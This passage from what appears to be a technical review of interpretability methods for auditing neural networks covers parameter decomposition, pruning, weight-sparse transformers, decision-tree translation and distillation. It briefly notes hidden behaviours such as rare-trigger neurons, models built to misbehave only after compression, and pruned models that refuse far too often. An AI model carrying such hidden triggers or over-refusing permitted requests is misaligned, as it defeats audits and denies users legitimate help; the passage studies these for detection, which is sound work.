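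In the model's second layer, one pair of query and key parts accounts for much of the attention to the tokens just before the current one. The query part matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key part on 99.8 per cent. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, whereas removing any other query part in the layer made no visible difference. The behaviour is spread across more than one head, although researchers often attribute it to a single "previous-token head". An auditor who switched off only the model's obvious candidate for that head would leave some of the behaviour in place.

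Another query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It pairs with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", picking out phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The label "finds the subject of the verb" would overstate what these pairs do, because the "it" pair often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Circuits that pass only the gentler tests

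For the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the parts responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for a small set that still predicted "her". They did this once with adversarial and random removal of the other parts, and once by simply leaving the other parts out. They then tested both circuits in three ways:

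| Circuit | Parts | Others left out | Others randomly reduced | Others adversarially reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Found by leaving the others out | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The figures are probabilities of "her". The six-part circuit leaves out the parts that favour other words, so it can't show how the model weighs those words against "her". One warning sign is that it predicts "her" with more confidence than the full model does. In other respects it looks like an ideal audit finding. Four of its parts carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the position where the model makes its prediction, and the other two recognise "lost" as a verb and favour a pronoun. The same six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". A search using random removal alone found 14 parts, which failed the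 adversarial test just as badly.

A second case allows a more direct check. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of output parts in the second attention layer from the model cuts this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same parts from the circuit they had found. When the other parts were left out, the probability stayed near 1, as if the layer were irrelevant. Under adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021, close to the model's 0.015.

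Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects much of the earlier research that finds circuits by masking parts of a network. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, so how widely it applies is unknown. Their larger circuits are also incomplete, as the fall to 0.443 shows, and they traced only the strongest paths through them. They estimated the links between parts from gradients, which can underestimate influence that passes through attention. One part on the main "princess" path also responds to scientific text, so not all the parts they traced have a single clear meaning.

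### Cost, settings and stability

The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model, and each step required several passes through the network. Judging by its published dimensions, the auxiliary transformer that predicts importances has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has to understand this transformer, because the removal tests check its predictions, but it adds to the compute needed to decompose large models.

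Several settings need tuning for each new model, especially the weight on importance minimality and the two learning rates. Setting that weight too high ruins the reconstruction, and setting it too low leaves too many parts active. The number of available parts and the weight on the remainder matter less.

Repeating the decomposition from a different random start gives noticeably different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each read or write vector to its closest counterpart in another run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. An auditor should therefore repeat the procedure and report findings that recur, such as "this behaviour spans several heads", rather than the numbers of individual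 parts.

Decomposing only what the model uses on certain texts takes less computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train on two streams of data. On the target texts, a few parts have to reproduce the output while an adversary reduces the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully in place and handles everything else. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this took about 7 per cent of the computation needed to decompose the same model fully. It found 1,638 parts, and a model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages (2 or more).

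The parts also depend on how narrow the set of target texts is. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 parts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Parts that always act together on the target texts can merge into one. The number of parts behind a behaviour is therefore a poor measure of its complexity unless the auditor also states which texts the decomposition used.

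### Editing a model through its parts

If a part does what its description says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and redirected its write vector towards the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix to produce the same change. The adjustment trained on 947 examples worked better than the manual edit and had fewer side effects. The one trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because the model happened to have parts devoted to emoticons.

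Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a harder test on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Programmers usually abbreviate numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd". Removing the parts specific to one of these completions erased that completion and barely changed the model on other text. The researchers then swapped the write vectors of two pairs of parts, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for this, and they tried only these two pairs, so the result is less likely to be luck. Still, a memorised two-letter abbreviation is an easy target compared with most of what an auditor would look for.

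Results on larger models are less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. On an odd-one-out test like the one for DUNE's subunits, where guessing scores 0.20, the method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. In Qwen, removing the parts that seemed most relevant to a feature was no more precise than removing parts at random.

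Their own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57, and its edits in Qwen were 6.7 times as precise as random ones. The method trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly and doesn't require them to sum to the original weights, so an auditor who uses it gives up the exact rewrite. The developers of this rival method ran the comparison themselves and split single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 together and found parts about as coherent as transcoder units. Even so, nobody has yet shown adversarial decomposition working well on a model with billions of parameters.

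Redundancy complicates edits at any scale. If two mechanisms can each produce the same output, training rewards keeping one and treating the other as unnecessary. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model that copies a number through either of two attention layers, and the targeted method missed many of the parts involved. They also found early signs of hidden duplicates in the CSS decomposition. An auditor who removes the parts behind an unwanted behaviour should therefore retest the edited model for that behaviour, since the remainder may contain a backup.

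## Pruning a network and training sparse counterparts

Pruning deletes weights or neurons, whereas parameter decomposition keeps every weight, if only in a remainder. Developers mostly prune models to make them cheaper to run, but some researchers hope that a smaller network is also easier to understand. Pruning includes several operations, which differ in how much of the network's function they preserve.

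Removing redundant neurons preserves the network's function exactly. For example, merging the two copies of h2 in the three-neuron version of the worked example gives back the two-neuron network. Removing a dead neuron, one that never activates, is also exact, but the auditor has to prove that it is dead. Suppose the worked example had an extra neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), with an outgoing weight of 5. It is zero on all four binary inputs, so it looks dead, but deleting it lowers the output by 5 when both inputs are 2. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger also looks dead on inputs without the trigger. A later neuron computing ReLU(−h1 − h2 − 1) would be provably dead, because h1 and h2 are never negative.

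Removing weak weights from the whole model only approximately preserves its function. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, a common method for language models, scores each weight by its size times the overall size of its input activation, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each unit. SliceGPT instead rotates the residual stream and deletes the coordinates that vary least.

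Cutting a model down to the part that performs one task is also approximate, and the pruned model can replace the original only on that task.

In the worked example, the connections to the output unit from h1 and h2 have weights of 1 and −2. Magnitude pruning would delete the connection from h1 because its weight is smaller in absolute value. Wanda multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of the activation, measured as the square root of its summed squares. Over the four binary inputs, this size is 2.45 for h1 and 1 for h2. The scores are 2.45 and 2, so Wanda would delete the connection from h2.

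| x1 | x2 | Correct output | Without h1 | Without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Wanda makes the better choice, since the output stays right in three cases out of four. If both inputs were 1 only once in a thousand cases, accuracy would be 99.9 per cent. But the network has lost the rule that the output should be 0 when both inputs are 1. Wanda gives h2 a low score because this rule seldom applies, and the score falls as the case becomes rarer.

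Magnitude pruning also depends on how the network is written. If h2 becomes ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10) with an outgoing weight of −0.2, the function is the same, but magnitude pruning now deletes h2 instead of h1. Wanda's choice doesn't change, because the larger activation makes up for the smaller weight.

### What compression changes while averages hold

Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that compression disproportionately harms performance on rare examples. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites this result alongside later evidence of losses in factual knowledge and less common languages. Answers on common examples can also change with little effect on average accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers largely cancel out. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises two studies of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision instead of deleting them. In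 one, 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between correct and incorrect while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. In the other, which covered 50 quantized models, up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The average KL divergence from the original, which developers usually report, was a poor guide to this number. By Felicio's figures, the most likely token can change in about 3 to 11 per cent of cases at an average divergence of 0.04, depending on the model and the text. This range is wide because a few tokens can account for most of the average.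 A divergence of 4 on one token in a hundred gives the same average as 0.04 on every token, but changes at most one of the hundred choices. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, matched the share of changed choices much more closely.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways and tested them on 16 tasks. Within each model, pruning and quantization removed short-answer abilities in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.875). The order didn't hold for tasks that need long answers, and under one common quantization method it didn't carry over from one model to another. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published list of fragile abilities.

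The format of a test also affects whether it detects damage from pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models on questions that the original models had answered correctly both with and without a list of options. The pruned models often still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer without the list. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) found that pruned models in smart-home tests lost details, such as which device to control, before they lost the general intent of a request. Heavy pruning also made some models refuse far too often, which a safety test that counts only harmful answers could score as an improvement.

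Researchers can sometimes trace the damage from pruning to particular weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70 per cent of the weights of an image classifier without retraining it. Accuracy on pictures of American alligators fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Zhang had already found the circuit for each class in the original model, and restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92 per cent. Across 100 classes pruned with Wanda, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage, measured by the probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. An auditor who has found the circuit behind an important behaviour can therefore check how much of that circuit pruning would remove. This check doesn't cover behaviours nobody has looked for, and a malicious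 developer can design a model to misbehave only after compression.

### Whether pruning makes neurons easier to read

Zhang mainly asked whether pruned networks are easier to interpret. Developers usually retrain a pruned model to recover its accuracy, so Zhang also retrained the original model without pruning it, to separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining.

| Measure | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned and retrained | 90% pruned and retrained |
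|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well a neuron separates one class from the rest | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Spread of a neuron's activity over classes | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |

After pruning, the weights fell into clearer groups, but the neurons became less specific to a class. The neurons of the 70 per cent model separated the classes slightly better than those of the retrained control, which is the strongest point in favour of pruning, but in a second classifier they separated them worse. The circuits for single classes didn't shrink either, taking up 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and 15.8 per cent in both pruned models. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

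Results for language models are mixed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three small models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. In Llama 3.2 1B, after Wanda removed 30 per cent of the weights, 96 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a close match, compared with 57 per cent of the most frequent fifth. This seems to contradict the evidence that pruning harms performance most on rare examples, but a surviving feature is weak evidence that the behaviour connected with it survived. A match means only that both autoencoders learned a similar direction, and switching off the features that survived affected the original model's output no more than switching off those that didn't.

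Borobia and colleagues also found that the autoencoder left 24 per cent of the activations unexplained in a heavily pruned Gemma 3 1B, down from 37 per cent before pruning. This is weak evidence that pruning simplifies a working model's activations, because the pruned model no longer worked as a language model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had risen from 64 to more than 110,000. In Llama, magnitude pruning made the activations harder to explain.

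Sparsity helps more when a network is trained with it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer, only eight of which could be active at once. An AI judge read a description of a neuron and then tried to tell texts that activated it from texts that didn't, a task on which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The judge's accuracy was 86.6 per cent for the sparse model, 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same prediction error, and 66.7 per cent for an ordinary model of the same width.

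Korznikov and colleagues then trained a narrower, ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. If ordinary models resemble this layer, deleting some of a neuron's weights is unlikely to leave it with a single role.

### Transformers trained with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at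 each point.

To compare these models with ordinary ones, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The researchers gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low. Nodes that were off were fixed at their average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct token.

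Like Arora and colleagues, the researchers tested each circuit on its own and then switched it off in the full model. The sparse models' circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. At any given task loss, they had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

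Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full sparse model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because it concerns inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.

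Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to reach the capability of leading models.

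### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the smaller circuits on two language tasks and, less clearly, on a third. It also shows that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect the full model. Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that completes phrases such as "when Leo smiled," with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. No sensible model would do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

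A second test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names in the pruning data always differed in gender, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these lacked the first rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on new prompts with two names of the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

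Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Zeroing usually gives smaller circuits and, Drori suspects, less faithful ones, so these failures don't directly refute the earlier circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish full faithfulness. The adversarial removals that Bushnaq and colleagues use would be a stricter check, and so would prompts on which the candidate rules give different answers.

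### Descriptions of single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on general text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places. They then restored the weight only at the places the program picked out. The program passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the increase in loss, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the places it picked out made up no more than half of the text.

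| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description (%) | Passes on new text (%) | Passes reliably over ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training data. The sparse model's pass rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the easiest test and 6.4 times on the strictest. Most of the dense model's passing descriptions therefore weren't reliably accurate on new text.

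Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have roles that the programs couldn't express, since most programs only checked for particular tokens. Even a reliable description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes, but it can still add detail to what an auditor learns from a neuron. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

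### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model trained from scratch is a different model from the one an auditor has to examine. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Each bridge sits before an attention or feedforward layer and has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeps only the largest entries to produce the sparse model's residual stream. A linear decoder translates in the other direction.

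Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs mixed models, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other runs all the remaining layers, and rewards outputs that match the dense model's.

An auditor can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and test its counterpart in the dense one. If a is the channel's value on the current prompt, a′ its value on a contrasting prompt and r the channel's row in the decoder, the dense model's activations change by

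s × (a′ − a) × r

where s sets the strength, from 0 to 1. The researchers tried this on two channels and a dense model with four layers. One channel recorded the type of an opening quotation mark. Changing it from double to single steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. The other recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

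These interventions took place in the dense model, so they show that it has directions carrying the same information at those points, but not that it computes or uses the information through the same connections. The researchers also picked both channels by hand, and training had adjusted the sparse model and the bridges so that translated activations would work in the dense model's later layers. A bridge is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but the auditor has to test each one on the dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals.

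Further training can also make an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this to attention, with the stated aim of reorganising the computation instead of preserving it. In GPT-2, the attention patterns before and after the change had limited overlap, though more than chance would predict. An auditor who studies the sparse version is therefore partly studying mechanisms that the original didn't have.

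### Sparse factors of existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. The method minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the layer's inputs h, while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. It improves one matrix while holding the other fixed, and then swaps them. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

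In the worked example, a single unit that reads x1 + x2 is enough:

(1 1; 1 1) = (1; 1) × (1 1)

This is exact and has four connections, as many as the original. For a 100-by-100 matrix of ones, the same kind of unit would need 200 connections instead of 10,000. Most trained matrices have no such simple form, so the product usually only approximates them.

On one matrix of GPT-2 Small, the method needed a few thousand tokens to come close to the original model's loss, compared with about a million for transcoders. At equal loss, its circuits for four tasks also needed fewer connections than those of transcoders or a version of adversarial parameter decomposition. The same pattern held in one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorizations with few zeros needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not from factorizing the matrix.

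Errors accumulate as the method replaces more of the model. After the researchers replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as a sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. That model still had about a third of its weights, making it much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The retraining optimized for good predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the rewritten model could have moved further from the original even as its loss improved.

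Yan and colleagues caution that the units depend on the sample of inputs, the starting point and the number of connections allowed. Adding back the remainder, W − AB, would make the rewrite exact, as in parameter decomposition.

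## Distilling a network or translating it into another kind of model

An auditor can turn a network into a different kind of model, such as a decision tree, or train a new model to imitate it. A tree can reproduce the original exactly but may be enormous. An imitation can be as small as the auditor likes, but it isn't guaranteed to behave like the original on every input.

### Translating a network into a decision tree

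Once we know which ReLU neurons are on, meaning that their activations are above 0, the network's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The worked example has two neurons and therefore four conceivable patterns. With s = x1 + x2, they are:

| h1 | h2 | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s |
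| off | on | s ≤ 0 and s > 1 | none, because no input meets both conditions |

The three possible patterns give the worked example's small decision tree again, with branching points at s = 0 and s = 1.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the same approach works for any network whose neurons are piecewise linear, as ReLU neurons are. If we fix the on-off pattern, the sums in the first layer are linear in the inputs, so those in the second layer are too, and so on to the output. Whether each neuron is on then depends on a linear inequality in the inputs. Together, these inequalities define a flat-sided region of the input space in which a single linear formula gives the network's output.

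Their method, OpenBox, finds the regions and the formula for each. In an image classifier, the weights in a formula show which pixels count for or against a class. For a network that told ankle boots from bags, the weights highlighted parts such as the boot's ankle and heel. Every image in a region gets the same weights, so two slightly different images get the same explanation unless a border lies between them.

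A complete list of regions could settle some audit claims. If the applicant's postcode has a weight of zero in every formula of a loan-scoring network, the score can't depend on the postcode, because the output of a ReLU network never jumps at a border between regions. Testing individual applications could not prove this.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) develops typed affine decision structures, which are trees that can merge equivalent branches and leave out impossible ones. These structures also allow arithmetic, so subtracting one network's structure from another's gives a third that contains the exact difference between the networks' outputs for every input.

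The paper's running example is also exclusive-or, but its simplest solution is |x1 − x2|, which two ReLU neurons can compute:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

This network agrees with the worked example on all four binary inputs. Subtracting its output from that of the worked example shows what happens elsewhere. Where x1 is at least as large as x2, the difference is:

| Region | Worked example minus \|x1 − x2\| |
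|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | x2 − x1 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | 2x2 |
| s > 1 | 2 − 2x1 |

The other half is the same with x1 and x2 exchanged. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the difference is twice the distance to the nearest edge, so the two networks agree along every edge and differ everywhere inside. The difference is largest at (½, ½), where the worked example gives 1 and the other network gives 0. Schlüter and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between two networks they had trained on exclusive-or. Those networks differed by more than 0.3 only in eight regions, all near the centre of the square.

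### How quickly the tree grows

Each extra ReLU neuron can double the number of activation patterns, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ, though most never occur. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, and its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions, out of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. Training a network of the same shape with constraints that favour few, non-negative weights reduced the number of regions to 41, but this produces a new network, so it doesn't help with an existing one.

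The number of regions still becomes a problem as networks grow. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that their structures can be exponentially larger than the network. A follow-up paper, *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023), treats a full explanation of even a medium-sized network as infeasible and instead restricts the structure to a small part of the input space, such as slight variations of one image. An auditor could use the restricted structure to check a claim about those inputs, but not one about the whole model.

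Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, reduce the cost with a method called RENTT, which builds only the branches that a given dataset uses. They tested it on networks that classify flowers, patients, wines, cars and forests:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
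| Wine Quality | 12 | 92 | 92 | 68 |
| Iris | 12 | 77 | 77 | 114 |
| Diabetes | 12 | 75 | 75 | 169 |
| Car Evaluation | 12 | 94 | 94 | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 96 | 88 | 88 | 7,638,684 |

Each tree's outputs match its network's apart from rounding, but the forest network's tree is far too large to read. The network has fewer than 6,000 weights, while its tree has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 examples in the dataset. Each node is also harder to read than one in an ordinary decision tree, because it tests a weighted sum of many inputs instead of a single input.

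A network that computes a simple function can still have a large tree. Monke and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of a single number, a function with only two linear pieces, and the network's tree had 39 nodes. They describe such trees as too complex to understand directly, and use them to calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

Speed is less of an obstacle. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. Monke and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, for 10,000 hidden neurons, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the earlier method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

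RENTT is faster partly because it leaves out branches that the data don't use, so the tree can't produce an output for an input that needs one of them. If the data for the worked example didn't include (1, 1), the tree would lack the branch for s above 1. The auditor has to keep the original network to add any missing branch when such an input appears. Even if the postcode had zero weight in every region found, it could still affect the output in the regions left out. However, an input without a branch is a useful warning that the network is operating in a region the data didn't cover.

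The translation into a tree is exact only for piecewise linear networks. Smooth functions such as GELU have to be approximated with straight pieces, and each additional piece multiplies the possible branches. Attention also multiplies internal values by one another, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear even if its neurons are. Exact trees are therefore an option for small networks, such as some credit or medical models, but not for large language models.

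### Training a student on the original's outputs

Distillation avoids the growth in size by giving up exactness. It trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the original, the teacher. The student can be a smaller network or a different kind of model. Chu and colleagues mention that Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a network into a "soft" decision tree.

The usual loss is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the training inputs:

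loss = average of [p1 ln(p1/q1) + p2 ln(p2/q2) + …]

Here p1 is the teacher's probability for the first possible answer and q1 the student's, and so on. As with compressed models, a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the two models choose the same answer:

| Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Loss | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.027 | yes |
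| 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | 0.0003 | no |

Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence, because two models that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on 20 per cent of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones.

A student may fail to copy its teacher for reasons other than being too small. In 2021 Samuel Stanton and colleagues showed that students often differed noticeably from their teachers even when both had the same architecture, which made a perfect copy possible. They attributed this largely to the difficulty of the optimisation, since students didn't fully match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. Some students were nevertheless more accurate than their teachers. A developer may welcome this, but it is a problem for an auditor studying the teacher's mistakes, because the student may not reproduce them.

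Even a student that matches its teacher perfectly on the training inputs may use a different mechanism, so studying the student can mislead an auditor about the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the network from the worked example, and a student of the same shape is trained only on the four binary inputs. The student could match the teacher on all four by computing |x1 − x2|, which uses the difference between the inputs, while the teacher adds them.

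Unlike someone learning from a fixed dataset, the auditor can get the teacher's output for any input. Adding (½, ½) to the training inputs would rule out |x1 − x2|. But a large model has far too many possible inputs to cover this way, and students can fail on unfamiliar ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that there is always a gap between the interpretation of an imitation and the actual mechanism of its target.

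### Converting one architecture into another

Matching internal activations as well as outputs can bring the student closer to the teacher. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, do this while replacing a network piece by piece. They train each new part to produce activations similar to those of the part it replaces, adjusting the earlier replacements at the same time. Their main similarity measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. After replacing every part, they train the new network on the task itself.

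They compared the results with networks of the new type trained with the same budget but without an original to imitate. They also repeated the procedure with an untrained original with random weights.

| Conversion | Original | Converted | Converted from untrained original | No original to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a fully connected network | 69.7 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 40.0 |
| DINOv2 to a version without attention | 81.0 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
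| GPT-2 to a recurrent network | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 |

The first two rows give accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The last two give perplexity, for which lower is better.

The procedure clearly helps to train architectures that are otherwise hard to train, but it is much less convincing as a way to preserve what a particular model learned. Imitating an untrained network, which has learned nothing, raised the fully connected network's accuracy by about 21 points, and imitating a trained one instead added only about one more point. Most of the final network's abilities must therefore come from the last stage of training on the task.

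Subramaniam and colleagues report performance but not how often the original and converted networks give the same answer. In the first row, the accuracies differ by 7.5 percentage points, so the answers must differ on at least 7.5 per cent of images, and the share could be far higher. A converted network is best treated as a new model that needs its own audit.

### Replacing one layer at a time

A more cautious approach replaces single layers and keeps most of the original network. The most common replacement for a feedforward layer is the transcoder, a wider layer with few active units. The transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens while the rest of the language model stays frozen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

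The transcoder that Paulo and Belrose trained for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M has the form

f(x) = TopK(xW1 + b1) W2 + xWskip + b2

TopK keeps the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The term xWskip is a direct linear path from input to output, which improves the approximation without making the units harder to interpret. Training minimises the average squared difference between f(x) and the original layer's output. This difference doesn't directly measure how much an error in the layer's output affects the model's final prediction.

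Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that transcoders lose accuracy because they are too restrictive. Apart from any direct path, a transcoder with 32 active units has to build its output from 32 fixed vectors, even if the output has 768 entries. Their alternative, the mixture of decoders, keeps a full set of dense activations z and makes the next step sparse instead:

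output = a1 (zW1) + a2 (zW2) + … + aN (zWN)

Each W is a complete output matrix, called an expert, and only a few of the weights a are nonzero for any given token. The GPT-2 version has 21,490 experts. Storing them separately would take about 51 billion numbers, so they share a single matrix D, and each expert only rescales the entries of zD. If zD is (2, −1, 4) and the active experts' combined factors are (0.5, 1, 0), the output is (1, −1, 0). The whole layer then needs 37.7 million numbers, the same as the transcoder in the comparison.

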